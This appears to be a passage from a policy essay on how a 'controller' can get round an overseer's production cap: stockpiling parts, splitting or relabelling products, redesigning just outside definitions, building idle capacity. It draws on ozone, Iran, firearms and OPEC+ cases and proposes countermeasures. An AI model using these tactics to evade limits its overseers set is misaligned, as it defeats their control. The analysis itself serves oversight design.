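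The treaty's Technology and Economic Assessment Panel (TEAP) reports in its *Progress Report* (2026) that feedstock use of ozone-depleting substances was 1,947,949 tonnes in 2024, slightly less than the year before. About half was HCFC-22, which has an ozone weight of only 0.055, so its 990,395 tonnes are equivalent to about 54,000 tonnes of CFC-11. The total in tonnes therefore greatly overstates the potential damage. Even so, UNEP recorded that almost 596,000 tonnes of substances the treaty has phased out were produced in 2024, nearly all of them CFCs, carbon tetrachloride and methyl chloroform.

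Reimann and colleagues project that ozone over the middle latitudes will recover in 2073 if leaks continue at present rates, compared with 2066 if the leak rate is 0.5%. They give a range of 6 to 11 years for the delay. The result depends on forecasts of industrial demand and on leak rates that experts still dispute. For halon-1301, the model in UNEP's *Progress Report* (2026) matches atmospheric measurements with 26% of feedstock production escaping. Reimann and colleagues found no conclusive evidence for such a high rate and used 3.6%, but they calculated that 26% would delay recovery by another four years.

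None of this requires anyone to break the rules. Some of the growth comes from the treaty's success, because companies that replace the refrigerants it now restricts increase demand for carbon tetrachloride, an uncounted feedstock used to make the replacements.

The parties could add feedstock to the count at an assumed leak rate. At 4.3%, 1,000 tonnes of carbon tetrachloride would lose 43 tonnes, which would add about 47 tonnes to the calculated total at the chemical's weight of 1.1. Unless inspectors measured each plant's emissions separately, the count would be too high for plants that leaked less than the assumed rate and too low for plants that leaked more. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–17 July 2026* (2026) records that governments postponed a decision on feedstocks in November 2025. Their next full meeting is due in November 2026.

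#### Other gaps in the count

Production is a proxy for emissions, which the treaty aims to reduce. According to *Unfinished business after five decades of ozone-layer science and policy*, old air conditioners, refrigerators and insulating foams still leak CFCs, which could delay recovery of the ozone hole by up to six years. A limit on new production does not prevent leaks from goods already in use.

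A cap that applies only to listed substances also leaves out others, such as the industrial solvent dichloromethane. *Rapid increase in dichloromethane emissions from China inferred through atmospheric observations* estimates that China's emissions rose from 231,000 tonnes in 2011 to 628,000 in 2019. If global emissions stayed at the 2019 level, Antarctic ozone could recover about five years later than it would with no dichloromethane emissions. The increase alone does not show that producers were avoiding the treaty, since dichloromethane has many uses of its own.

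Exemptions that depend on purpose are particularly hard to check. The treaty exempts methyl bromide used to fumigate goods in quarantine or before shipment, but the gas is the same whatever its use, so an inspector cannot identify an exempt tonne by testing it. TEAP reports 8,935 tonnes of production for these exempt uses in 2024, and says recent surveys found unreported uses in sectors with neither approval nor an exemption.

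Production that breaks the Montreal Protocol is unusually easy to detect, because the chemicals mix into air that anyone can sample. *A renewed rise in global HCFC-141b emissions between 2017–2021* reports that researchers found unexpected CFC-11 emissions between 2012 and 2017, probably from production that broke the treaty. They traced about 60% of the increase to eastern China. Few factory products leave such a trace, and someone overseeing a cap on pump production would have no equivalent way to check a false production report.

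### Counting several units at once

Since every unit of measurement misses something, an overseer might impose several limits together. Number and mass make a useful pair. Suppose a standard pump weighs 50 kilograms. A limit of 1,000 pumps alone lets the controller make bigger ones, and a limit of 50 tonnes alone lets it make more small ones. With both limits, it can't make bigger pumps or more small ones without cutting back elsewhere, though it can still make a better pump of the same weight.

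New START's three limits had a similar effect. A bomber counted as only one warhead, however many weapons it could carry, but it also took up one of the 700 places for deployed missiles and bombers, so neither country could add bombers indefinitely.

Adding limits helps less when they all have the same gap. Suppose the pump plant is limited to both 1,000 finished pumps and 80,000 standard hours a month. Kits and stored sets now compete with finished pumps for the same hours, so the plant can no longer use them to expand. Pumps from an outside supplier use none of the plant's hours and are still profitable, so the controller orders 2,000 of them and the total stays at 3,000.

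Adding a limit on the plant's machine hours would not change this, because all three rules would apply only to this plant. A limit on bearings that applied to every bearing maker would also affect the outside supplier, which needs bearings too. Which producers the rules cover can therefore matter more than how many different things they count.

Each added limit also requires more verification. Satellites were enough to count launchers in 1972, but New START needed inspectors, regular data exchanges and detailed rules about what the inspectors could examine. A factory would need similar records for every production stage that was counted, and its managers might reasonably object to giving an outsider that much commercial information.

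Extra limits can also block ordinary production. Suppose a bad batch of castings forces the pump plant to scrap a tenth of its sets of parts. Finishing 1,000 pumps then takes about 88,400 hours, so under a strict limit of 80,000 hours the plant could finish only about 900. The overseer might raise the limit to 90,000 hours to allow for such months. In a normal month, this would leave 10,000 hours unused, enough to make 131 extra sets of parts. If the controller made these every month, it could store more than 1,500 sets in a year without breaking either limit.

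## Stockpiling unfinished goods

Storing parts is probably the simplest way to get around a cap on finished goods, because the controller needs no new buyer, supplier or building. The component lines make more parts than the assembly hall can use under the cap, and the surplus builds up just before the stage where output is counted. If the cap later lapses, resets or rises, the hall can assemble the surplus into finished goods at short notice.

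### Six months at the pump plant

The pump plant runs its component lines at full capacity and stores 2,000 surplus sets a month. After six months it has 12,000 sets, each with 95% of the labour already done. If the cap then ends, the hall can finish 4,000 pumps a month, so it needs three months to use up the stored sets.

| Month | Pumps finished | Sets in store at month's end, if the component lines stop after month 6 | Sets in store at month's end, if they keep running |
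|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| 6 | 1,000 | 12,000 | 12,000 |
| 7 | 4,000 | 8,000 | 11,000 |
| 8 | 4,000 | 4,000 | 10,000 |
| 9 | 4,000 | 0 | 9,000 |

Assembling the 12,000 sets takes 48,000 hours of labour. Making the same pumps from the beginning would take 960,000.

The burst of output is useful only if there is demand for the pumps. New orders come to at most 3,000 a month, which the component lines could supply without any stock. But the cap left 2,000 orders a month unfilled, and if those customers waited, the plant has a backlog of 12,000. The stored sets let the hall make 1,000 pumps a month beyond new orders and clear the backlog in a year, while the component lines alone could only keep up with new orders.

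How the cap changes also matters. If it rose from 1,000 to 2,000 pumps a month, the component lines could keep up and the plant would not need its stock. A monthly reset would not help the controller either, because the allowance for each new month is only 1,000. But under an annual cap of 12,000, a plant that began January with 12,000 sets in store could use up the year's allowance by the end of March.

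Stockpiling is a bet that the cap will not last. Suppose a set costs 300 to make and is worthless if the plant never uses it, while storage and the money tied up cost 20. If p is the chance that the plant eventually sells the pump at its usual gain of 100, then:

expected gain per set = 100p − 300(1 − p) − 20

At p = 0.95 the gain is 60, as in the earlier table of options. At p = 0.8 it is zero, so a controller would not make the sets if it saw more than a one-in-five chance of never using them. A cap with a known expiry date therefore encourages stockpiling more than a permanent cap does.

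### Latent output and breakout time

Latent output is finished product that a plant could make quickly from existing stock and capacity but has not yet counted. The simplest estimate looks only at stock:

latent output = minimum over all components i of (Sᵢ / qᵢ)

Here Sᵢ is the stock of component i and qᵢ is the number used in each product. Suppose the plant keeps its rotors as loose parts and has 20,000 bearings and 12,000 of every other part. Each pump needs two bearings, so latent output is 10,000 pumps, and extra casings would not raise it.

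A controller could exploit this formula by storing everything except seals. Latent output would then be zero on paper, even if a supplier could deliver thousands of seals within days. A better estimate includes what the plant can make or buy in the time available. If rᵢ is the number of component i that it can obtain each month, and a is the hall's monthly capacity, then:

output within t months = the smaller of a × t and the minimum over i of (Sᵢ + rᵢt) / qᵢ

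Breakout time is the time needed to turn latent output into a given quantity of finished product. In the formula, it is the smallest t at which output reaches that quantity. For 12,000 pumps, it is three months with the full stock and four months with no stock.

The stock shortens breakout by only a month because the hall is now the bottleneck. If a second shift doubled the hall's capacity to 8,000 pumps a month, breakout would take six weeks with the stock and still four months without it. Stockpiles shorten breakout most when the early stages of production are slow and the last stage is fast.

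### Tools for counting unfinished goods

Manufacturers track unfinished goods for their own reasons, mainly cost, and an overseer could borrow their methods.

One measure is echelon inventory, which became the basis of multi-stage stock planning after Clark and Scarf's *Optimal Policies for a Multi-Echelon Inventory Problem* (1960). *Multiechelon Production/Inventory Systems* (van Houtum, 2006) defines a stage's echelon stock as everything stored there, on its way to later stages or stored at them, minus unfilled customer orders. A search of the pump plant for loose bearings might find none, because the workers have already fitted them to rotors. The echelon stock of bearings includes the 24,000 inside the stored rotors. But if customers are waiting for 12,000 pumps, which contain 24,000 bearings, subtracting those orders brings the figure to zero. An overseer would therefore need the physical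 total, before the subtraction.

That subtraction can also make a plant stockpile unintentionally. Clark and Scarf proved that, for a chain of stages without capacity limits, the cheapest policy is to top up each stage's echelon stock, counting goods already on their way to it, to a fixed level. If customers order 3,000 pumps a month, a program following this policy orders 3,000 sets a month, even when the cap holds assembly to 1,000, because it subtracts unfilled orders from the stored sets. The store then grows by 2,000 sets a month, but the program's calculation shows no surplus.

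Little's law connects the size of a stock to how fast it turns over. The average number of items in a system (L) equals their average arrival rate (λ) multiplied by the average time they spend there (W):

L = λW

*Little's Law as Viewed on Its 50th Anniversary* (Little, 2011) explains that this works because each item in a queue is also accumulating waiting time, so both sides of the equation add up the same waiting. Little also proves a version for a limited period that ends with some items still in the queue, which suits a growing store. Over the six months, the pump plant's store holds 6,000 sets on average. The average set spends two months there, counting time only up to the end of the period for sets still inside. Dividing 6,000 by 2 gives 3,000 arrivals a month, three times the cap. An overseer could therefore use stock counts and date stamps to calculate how much the component lines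 produce, without seeing their records.

The law holds whatever order the sets leave in, but the overseer has to check the dates on the sets still in store. If the hall always took the newest sets, those would have waited hardly any time, while some of the sets left behind would have been there for almost six months.

A firm can also limit its stock directly. In *To Pull or Not to Pull*, Hopp and Spearman (2004) explain that when work enters a production line faster than the line can finish it, output stays at capacity and work in progress "builds without bound". The cap makes the pump plant's stock of parts grow in the same way. Under CONWIP (constant work in progress), a new job can start only when a finished one leaves. With a limit of 500 sets, the component lines would have to slow to 1,000 sets a month, and the plant could never stock parts for more than 500 pumps.

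Hopp and Spearman argue that work in progress is easier to control than output because managers can observe it directly, whereas they have to estimate a line's capacity. An overseer could likewise find an overfull store in a single unannounced visit. But companies limit work in progress to run more efficiently, and Hopp and Spearman acknowledge that managers override nearly all such limits in some circumstances, such as a breakdown further down the line. An overseer would have to decide which of those exceptions to accept.

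### Iran's limit on enriched uranium

Iran's 2015 nuclear agreement with six world powers capped its stock of an intermediate material, partly enriched uranium. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Natural uranium contains 0.7%, most power reactors use fuel with a few per cent, and weapons typically use about 90%. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation estimates that reaching 20% takes about 90% of the effort needed for weapons-grade material. As with the pumps, most of the work comes before the last stage, so a limit on weapons-grade uranium alone would have taken effect too late.

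The agreement limited Iran to 300 kilograms of uranium enriched to no more than 3.67%, for 15 years. According to *3. Uranium*, part of a guide to the deal by Harvard's Belfer Center, Iran was nearly 12 tonnes over the limit when the deal was made. It could sell the surplus abroad or dilute it to the natural level.

The Arms Control Association's *Understanding the JCPOA* (Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, the deal's formal name) explains that the 300-kilogram limit covered uranium as both gas and powder, so Iran could not meet it by turning one into the other. Uranium in finished reactor fuel did not count, because recovering it is difficult and inspectors would have noticed quickly. An overseer of the pump plant might similarly exempt motors already built into other machines, if removing them cost more than buying new ones.

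In nuclear policy, breakout time refers more narrowly to the time a country would need to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb. *3. Uranium* uses the International Atomic Energy Agency's figure of 25 kilograms of uranium-235, and puts Iran's breakout time at two to three months before the deal and about a year during the deal's first decade. The stock limit and limits on centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, together produced this increase. Some experts thought the true figure could be a few months shorter if Iran improved its machines or exceeded the limits. The estimate excludes the time needed to build a weapon, and NTI's *Nuclear 101* expresses doubt that a government seeking one would base its policy on such calculations.

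The United States left the deal in 2018. In May 2019 Iran announced that it would no longer observe the stock limit, and on 1 July it passed 300 kilograms of gas, which contain 202 kilograms of uranium, according to the Arms Control Association (2022). The last stock that inspectors accounted for, in 2025, was roughly 45 times larger: 440.9 kilograms of highly enriched uranium (up to 60%) and 8,599.6 kilograms at lower levels, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation calculates that bringing Iran's 60% material to weapons grade would add only about 1% to the work already done on it. By November 2024, the center estimated Iran's breakout time at a week or less.

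Iran broke the limit openly rather than exploiting a counting rule. Its case still shows how far a growing intermediate stock can shorten breakout time, although Iran also installed more advanced centrifuges.

Inspectors have been unable to verify the stock at all since June 2025, when Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites. A second war began in February 2026. In September the agency's board reported Iran to the UN Security Council for the first time in 20 years, over a long-running investigation into uranium traces at undeclared sites, according to ABC News' *UN nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the UN Security Council* (2026). The agency said in November that it could not rule out diversion of the material. The Times of Israel's *UN agency can't confirm Iran hasn't diverted nuclear material from peaceful activity* reports that the agency does not know the exact location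 of an enrichment plant that Iran declared at Isfahan.

A stock can be easier to check than a production total, but only if inspectors can reach it. Iran denies seeking a bomb. On 29 November its nuclear chief said the UN watchdog cannot demand inspections while refusing to condemn the strikes, according to The Times of Israel's *Iran says UN watchdog cannot demand inspections without condemning strikes* (2026).

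### Buffer stocks and allowances

Few factories could work without spare parts. Machines break down, deliveries arrive late and orders fluctuate. Hopp and Spearman argue that a plant always absorbs this variability by holding extra stock, keeping spare capacity or making customers wait. Toyota, for example, relied less on stock after it left two-hour gaps between shifts, which gave workers time to make up lost production. An overseer who bans spare parts may therefore push a plant to keep spare capacity instead, which can also shorten breakout time.

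Some firms deliberately build up stock just before final assembly. Hopp and Spearman describe how Moog, a maker of precision valves, was in danger of losing customers, partly because its products took 16 to 20 weeks to arrive. It set up stores for most of its components, and the wait fell to less than four weeks. Someone who saw only the stores could not have distinguished them from stock built up for a burst of output. Growth over time is a more useful sign than size, since an ordinary buffer should level off once it covers the usual delays, though a firm might also spend months building stock for a busy season.

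An overseer will usually have to allow some stock, as American drug quotas do for reserves. Suppose the pump plant may keep 1,000 sets, enough to cover a month without deliveries, though in most months it needs perhaps 250. A controller that expects the cap to end has reason to keep the store full anyway, which gives it 750 more sets than the plant normally needs, ready to be made into pumps once the cap ends. This is still far better than a surplus of 12,000, and the stock stops growing once it reaches the limit.

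The controller can also influence the size of the allowance. It knows more than the overseer about breakdowns and late deliveries, and it may choose the suppliers. A cheap but unreliable supplier would save money and justify a larger allowance. Offering more models of pump would also justify a larger allowance if each model needed its own spare parts.

Separate allowances also add up. If the plant could keep 1,000 pumps' worth of material at each of four stages, it could stockpile 4,000 pumps' worth without breaking any limit. A limit on physical echelon stock at the first stage would prevent this, because it would cover the material at that stage and all later ones. A material balance, which checks that opening stock plus inflows equals outflows plus closing stock, could help confirm the figures.

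The latent-output formula suggests a tighter allowance. If only motors arrive late, the plant needs 1,000 spare motors but not 1,000 spare casings. An overseer who allowed 1,000 motors and 100 casings would limit latent output from stock to 100 pumps and still protect the plant against late motors. This works only if casings are slow to make or buy. It would also give the controller a reason to report that its casing supplier had become unreliable.

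## Splitting and relabelling products

Stored parts earn the controller nothing until it can assemble them. If it sells them now in a form that the counting rule does not treat as a pump, it gets most of the money at once and no longer depends on the cap ending. It can split the product into parts that are each uncounted and sell those, redesign the product to fall just outside the definition, or relabel it and sell it unchanged under a name the cap does not cover.

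### Three versions of an uncounted pump

The kits in the earlier table of options are an example of splitting, because the buyers do the final assembly. If the overseer starts counting kits, the controller can pack the casing and rotor in one box and the motor and seal in another, and sell them on separate invoices. Each box then looks like spare parts, which any pump maker might sell.

A producer can redesign a product so that it falls outside the rule's definition. If the rule defines a pump as a machine that moves at least 10 cubic metres of water an hour, and the standard model moves exactly that much, an engineer can trim the impeller slightly so that the new model moves 9.8. Customers would hardly notice, but the cap would no longer apply. An inspector's test would only confirm that the new model is exempt, as naval inspectors might have done with ships designed around treaty definitions.

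Relabelling changes only the paperwork. The plant invoices 2,000 standard pumps as "cooling modules", a product not listed in the cap. An inspector can expose this by comparing a module with a pump, as long as the rule defines pumps by their physical features and not by the maker's name for them. Relabelling is harder to expose when two products really do overlap, or when the exemption depends on what the buyer intends to use the product for.

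### Unfinished frames in American firearms law

US firearms law has had to define when a part counts as a whole firearm, although it does not cap production. The Gun Control Act of 1968 requires firearm makers and dealers to hold licences, keep sales records, mark their products with serial numbers and run background checks on buyers. These duties apply only to objects that are legally "firearms", so the definition works much like a counting rule.

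A federal law of 1938 treated "any part or parts" of a weapon as a firearm. The 1968 Act kept only a few parts, chiefly the frame or receiver, the basic structure that houses the firing mechanism. According to the U.S. Supreme Court's *Bondi v. VanDerStok* (2025), Congress presumably chose this part for its special role in building a gun. It is also convenient to regulate, since a gun normally has one such structure but many screws and springs. The drawback is that the Act does not cover barrels, triggers and stocks sold alone, so its reach depends heavily on when a piece of metal or plastic becomes a frame.

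In 1968 this hardly mattered, because few people could afford the equipment to make a gun at home. Cheaper manufacturing later let companies sell kits with unfinished frames, and some sellers argued that these were not firearms. Police forces sent about 1,600 guns without traceable serial numbers to the federal government in 2017 and more than 19,000 in 2021.

The Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF) responded with *Definition of “Frame or Receiver” and Identification of Firearms* (2022), a rule that extended the Act's duties to kits that a buyer can "readily" turn into a working weapon and to partly complete frames that a buyer can readily finish. To decide whether the work can be done readily, ATF considers the time, skill and equipment it takes, among other factors. The rule does not cover raw material, such as an unmachined casting. ATF also began to consider the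 tools, instructions and marketing material supplied with an item, where previously it had looked only at the item itself.

Manufacturers and gun owners challenged the rule before it took effect, arguing that the Act could never cover a parts kit or an unfinished frame. The U.S. Supreme Court rejected this argument by seven votes to two in March 2025. Because the claim was so broad, the majority needed only one counterexample for kits and one for frames. For kits, it used a product that a first-time user had turned into a pistol in 21 minutes. The Act lists starter guns as weapons, although converting one to fire bullets can take most of an hour, so the majority concluded that a kit needing no more work than that could also qualify. For frames, it used one that a novice could finish in minutes.

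Justice Neil Gorsuch, who wrote the opinion, also argued from ordinary language that people call an unfinished manuscript a novel and a flat-pack purchase a table because the intended function is obvious. He accepted that this has limits, since a few lines of prose are not a novel and some kits are too incomplete to be weapons. He compared the problem to the old puzzle of how many grains one can remove from a heap of sand before it stops being a heap. The Court left it to later cases to decide where the line falls.

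Justice Clarence Thomas dissented. He pointed out that Congress wrote "may readily be converted" into the clause on weapons but not the clause on frames, and that ATF itself had relied on that difference in a 2021 court filing. He also objected to classifying an object by what comes with it. His opinion reproduces two ATF pictures of similar unfinished receivers, only one of which is a firearm under the rule, because it comes with a jig and drill bits.

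The overseer of the pump plant might want the approach that Thomas criticised, because a casing boxed with a motor, a rotor and assembly instructions is closer to a pump than a casing on its own. But under that approach an inspector can no longer classify a casing just by examining it. The inspector has to consider the whole sale, and the controller decides how that is arranged.

Justice Samuel Alito dissented for a different reason. He agreed that the Act covered the majority's two examples, but doubted that a rule should survive merely because some of its applications are lawful, a test that hardly any agency rule would fail.

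On 17 August 2026 Reed O'Connor, a federal judge in Texas, held the rule unconstitutional on two grounds that the Supreme Court had not considered, as reported in The Daily Record's *Biden-era ‘ghost guns’ restrictions are unconstitutional, judge rules* (2026). The grounds were the right to bear arms and vagueness. TechSpot's *Judge says ATF cannot decide when a piece of 3D-printed plastic legally...* (2026) explains that the ATF weighs eight factors and that the list is not exhaustive. O'Connor found that this leaves people guessing whether the law covers a part. He wrote that the decision is "left to the subjective determination of the ATF" (quoted in Clements, *Federal judge strikes down Biden-era ‘ghost gun’ restrictions*, 2026). His order protects only the plaintiffs, so everyone else must still follow the rule. The government can appeal.

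### Crude oil and condensate

Whether oil counts toward a production quota can depend on what it is called. OPEC, the Organization of the Petroleum Exporting Countries, agrees output limits with Russia and several other exporters in a wider group called OPEC+. The limits for OPEC's own members have long covered crude oil but not condensate, a very light oil that is a gas underground and turns liquid at the surface. The Warsaw Institute notes that producers can blend condensate with crude once they have removed the remaining gas.

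Until the end of 2019, Russia's limit covered both crude oil and condensate. According to Neftegaz.RU, Russia had committed to cut output by around 230,000 barrels a day from its October 2018 level. It kept missing this target, and its energy minister, Alexander Novak, put much of the blame on condensate from new gas fields. In December 2019 OPEC+ agreed to exclude Russian condensate from the limit.

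With both liquids in the count, the arithmetic was:

counted cut = fall in crude − rise in condensate

According to Novak in Gulf Times, Russia's crude output in November 2019 was about 232,000 barrels a day below the starting level, a slightly larger cut than the deal required. A rise in condensate of only a few thousand barrels a day was therefore enough to put Russia in breach. Dropping condensate from the formula brought Russia into compliance without any change in production.

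The exemption's benefit to Russia was limited because condensate was also subtracted from its starting level. In TASS's *Russia was producing 760,000 bpd of gas condensate in October 2018* (2019), Novak gave 760,000 barrels a day as the amount to subtract. Russia could not replace that condensate with crude, but it could increase condensate production without limit. The group also raised Russia's required cut in crude to about 300,000 barrels a day. An Omani official had told Argus Media that other members would want less crude in return for an exemption.

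The change was defensible because it treated Russia like OPEC's members, and BloombergQuint's *How Russia Aims to Show OPEC+ Compliance This Quarter* calls the earlier treatment an anomaly. Novak's claim that Russia does not export condensate was a weaker argument. According to the Warsaw Institute, the gas company Novatek exports it from its Yamal plant in the Arctic. Even condensate that stays in Russia can free crude for export if refineries use it in place of crude.

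Compliance also became harder to check. S&P Global (2021) reports that Russia produced about 10.04 million barrels a day of crude and condensate together in December 2020, when its limit for crude alone was 8.99 million. Russia had not released separate figures. It was within its limit only if condensate was at least 1.05 million barrels a day, or 10.5% of the total. The Warsaw Institute puts the usual share at 7–8%. At 8%, Russian crude would have been about 250,000 barrels a day over the limit. But condensate's share had probably grown by then, since Russia had cut only crude, so outsiders could not tell from the total whether Russia had complied.

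Disputes over single fields matter more, because a decision can take a whole field out of the count. BNN Bloomberg (2019) noted that Kazakhstan might want the same exemption as Russia, since the liquids from its huge Karachaganak project are mostly condensate. Nigeria was pumping well above its quota in 2019, and Emmanuel Kachikwu, its oil minister until that year, argued that the output of a new field belonged in the exempt category. A laboratory test does not always resolve such a claim, because light crude shades into condensate and the industry has no single agreed density at which one becomes the other. A similar claim about the pump plant's cooling modules would be much easier to disprove.

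### The essential-character test

Customs officers have long dealt with split products, because many countries charge higher duties on finished goods than on parts. Thomas's dissent mentions a 1912 American case, *United States v. Citroen*, in which pearls already drilled for a necklace carried a different duty from pearls on a string, so an importer could change the duty by leaving the pearls unstrung.

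Most trading countries classify goods under the Harmonized System, which the World Customs Organization maintains. Under the system's General Rule of Interpretation 2(a), an incomplete or unfinished article counts as the finished one if it has the "essential character" of the finished one when presented to customs. The rule also covers unassembled articles. If this rule were applied to a cap, a pump kit would count as a pump even without its seal, so the controller could not escape the count by leaving out one cheap part. Rule 2(a) explicitly mentions unfinished articles, unlike the American clause on frames. This would avoid much of the argument between Gorsuch and Thomas, but it would not solve the problem of the heap.

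Carmakers often ship vehicles as kits for assembly abroad. Under Rule 2(a), a crate holding every part of a car counts as a car, even if assembly will take days. Some governments charge lower duties on these kits to attract assembly plants, so a kit is not in itself a sign of evasion. Classification is harder when the importer buys the tyres, seats and glass locally, and perhaps the engine too. Customs officers then have to judge whether the imported parts still have the character of a car, and two officers may reasonably disagree.

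The words "as presented" leave another gap. If the bodies arrive in March and the engines in April, neither shipment need have the essential character of a car. China tried to close this gap in 2005. When imported parts made up enough of a finished car, it charged carmakers the 25% rate for whole vehicles instead of the usual rate of about 10% for parts, even if the parts had come in many shipments. The World Trade Organization ruled against the charge in 2008, essentially because it depended on what manufacturers did with the parts after import, which made it an internal tax on foreign parts rather than a customs duty. That trade-law objection would not apply to a production cap, so its overseer could add up all the boxes that leave the pump plant in a month.

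Rule 2(a) does not cover the pump that moves 9.8 cubic metres an hour, because that pump is a finished product that falls outside the definition of the finished article. To include it, the overseer would have to go beyond customs practice and count any product that does substantially the same job as a pump.

### A controller that redesigns quickly

A broad test of this kind matters more when design is fast. Suppose the overseer has only a fixed definition, needs U months to notice each new model and amend the wording, and the controller then needs D months to bring out the next model. Then:

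share of time with an uncounted product on sale = U / (U + D)

If redesigning a product and amending the rule each take six months, the controller has an uncounted product half the time. If software cuts the redesign to two weeks, the controller has one 92% of the time. A controller that keeps the next design ready in advance gets close to 100%, however often the overseer amends the rule.

Under the broad test, the overseer does not need to amend anything. If the new model does the same job, it counts from its first day on sale, and a decision made two months later can fairly cover the units sold by then. Backdating an amendment to a fixed definition would be much harder to justify, because the controller had obeyed the wording in force.

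But the controller then has to guess how the inspector will decide. Suppose a kit earns 90 if the inspector accepts it as spare parts and costs a net penalty of 210 if the inspector counts it as a pump. If p is the chance that it counts:

expected gain per kit = 90(1 − p) − 210p

The gain is zero at p = 0.3. The controller would design a kit that fell just outside a fixed line, but under the vaguer test it has to stay well away from anything an inspector might call a pump, including designs nobody has thought of yet.

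The same uncertainty also harms honest trade. A repair kit with a casing, a seal and a rotor might earn the plant 15 but carry a 10% chance of counting as a pump. The plant then expects to lose 7.50 on each kit, so it stops selling them and customers cannot mend their pumps. Inspectors also have a harder job, because they must now defend a judgement instead of reading a number from a counter.

American firearms law softens this in two ways. Justice Brett Kavanaugh, writing separately in the U.S. Supreme Court's decision, conceded that the line is not entirely clear, but noted that most of the Act's penalties for sellers require proof that they knew they were breaking the law. The background-check duty has a lower standard, which worried him. Justice Sonia Sotomayor replied that a manufacturer in doubt can send its product to ATF for a decision, and that failing to ask might suggest bad faith.

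Advance decisions would help an honest pump plant, but they would also help a controller that can produce hundreds of designs a week, since it could submit them all and work out from the answers what the cap covers. The overseer could limit the number of applications or charge for each.

Another compromise is to publish fixed limits and use judgement only between them. A box might never count if it contains under 20 hours of the plant's labour, and always count if it contains over 60. The repair kit would not count if it contained under 20 hours. But a full set of parts contains 76 hours, so the controller could divide it into four boxes of 19 hours each. To catch this, the overseer would have to add up the boxes that each customer buys, which would give the controller a reason to sell them through four dealers.

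## Building capacity instead of output

A cap on output does not count a new assembly hall, which may finish nothing for years. Until it does, the hall gives inspectors no shipments to examine, unlike kits or renamed pumps, which have to leave the plant. Whoever controls the plant may still want the hall because it will be useful if the cap lapses. It can also be useful while the cap lasts, if the overseer bases later caps on what the plant could make or if idle machines strengthen their position in negotiations.

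### A second hall at the pump plant

If the controller builds a second assembly hall identical to the first, the counter still reads 1,000. But if the cap then ends, the plant can finish its 12,000 stored sets in six weeks instead of three months, just as it could with a second shift.

This matters most to the 12,000 customers already waiting. One hall would take a year to clear that backlog, while two halls can make 5,000 pumps a month beyond new orders and clear it in about ten weeks. If many customers would otherwise give up waiting within the year, the second hall could pay for itself in those ten weeks, although the plant would have little use for it afterwards.

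A permanent cap removes that reason to build, but a cap that follows capacity creates another. Suppose the overseer sets the monthly cap each year at a third of what the whole plant could make. Capacity is now 3,000 pumps a month, which gives the present cap of 1,000. Each extra unit of capacity then raises the cap by a third of a pump, and at a shadow price of 100:

value of one unit of capacity = 100 × 1/3 ≈ 33 a month

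If a unit of capacity costs less than 33 a month to own, the controller keeps building until the cap reaches 3,000, the most that customers will buy. By then the plant can make 9,000 pumps a month, and two thirds of that capacity sits idle. Without a cap, the controller would have no reason to build capacity beyond 3,000. A controller that already sells kits gains less from building, because its shadow price is only 10, so a unit of capacity is worth about 3 a month.

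The overseer could cancel the effect by lowering the fraction as the plant grows. That is harder when several producers share one fixed total Q in proportion to their capacities K:

quota of producer i = Q × Kᵢ / ΣK

Two plants with a capacity of 3,000 each would split a total of 2,000 equally. If one doubles its capacity, it gets 1,333 and the other gets 667. If the other then doubles too, both are back at 1,000 and have paid for new buildings that neither needs.

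### How OPEC+ turns capacity into quota

OPEC+ is moving towards a rule of this kind for crude oil. Libnanews explains the four figures involved. Capacity is what a country could produce over the long term, and the baseline is the reference figure that members adopt in their negotiations. Members apply cuts to the baseline to get each country's target, and actual production may differ from all three. For a percentage cut:

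target = baseline × (1 − cut)

With a 20% cut, a baseline of 4 million barrels a day gives a quota of 3.2 million, and a baseline of 5 million gives a quota of 4 million. If the baseline follows capacity, each new barrel of capacity raises the quota by 0.8 barrels.

In November 2025, OPEC+ members approved a method for assessing each country's "maximum sustainable production capacity", to serve as the reference for 2027 baselines. SHANA's *40th OPEC+ meeting sets course for market stability through 2026* reproduces OPEC's statement. Sputnik's *Several OPEC+ States to Hold Extra Consultations to Assess Output Capacity* (2026) quotes a new statement, in which the members endorsed the results on 29 November 2026, although some asked for further talks with the consultants, which must finish by the end of March. It also reports that the group will decide on quotas on 6 June 2027, or sooner if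 the market allows, so the assessment has not yet changed any country's quota.

The Saudi energy minister, Prince Abdulaziz bin Salman, said the process "rewards those who invest in their upstream," meaning exploration and drilling, according to Argus Media's *Opec+ agrees mechanism to set new production baselines* (2025). The assessments take planned drilling and new projects into account, and members can repeat the process every year.

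The change also has a reasonable defence, because some existing targets are above what the country can produce and so don't limit its output. According to the International Energy Agency's *Oil Market Report* (2026) for May, Nigeria's April target was 1.5 million barrels a day, while its sustainable capacity was 1.42 million. Russia's target also exceeded its capacity. A small cut to such a target takes no oil off the market. MEES (2025), an energy trade publication, expected the new baselines to help the group manage the market more effectively.

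Members now have a reason to argue that they could produce more. The consultants put Iraq's capacity at 4.9 million barrels a day, which Iraq considers too low, and Kazakhstan also disputes its figure, according to Mint's *OPEC+ fails to agree on 2027 oil output plan*. Iraq has warned that it could leave the group if its quota does not rise. The IEA's estimate for Iraq in May was close to the consultants', at 4.87 million. Both estimates are hard to test because the war in the Gulf had cut Iraqi output to 1.35 million barrels a day in April.

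### The United Arab Emirates leaves

The United Arab Emirates (UAE) is the clearest example of a producer that expanded capacity under a quota. The baseline for its quota was its October 2018 output of 3.168 million barrels a day. By July 2021 it claimed a capacity closer to 4 million, and its state oil company, ADNOC, planned to spend $122 billion over five years on growth, according to S&P Global (2021). The UAE refused to back a new OPEC+ deal unless its baseline was raised. World Oil's *UAE agrees on OPEC oil production hikes, with deal-breaking conditions* quotes its energy minister, Suhail al-Mazrouei: "We can not continue with our investors losing on their investment."

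The UAE's refusal won it a higher baseline, which would rise to 3.5 million barrels a day from May 2022 (Gnana, 2021, *Opec+ ends deadlock and will boost supply in August*). To get the deal through, the group also raised the baselines of Saudi Arabia, Russia, Iraq and Kuwait, so the UAE's spare capacity led to looser limits for five members. Argus Media's *Opec+ reaches deal to raise production from August* puts the combined increase at 1.633 million barrels a day, about five times the UAE's own gain.

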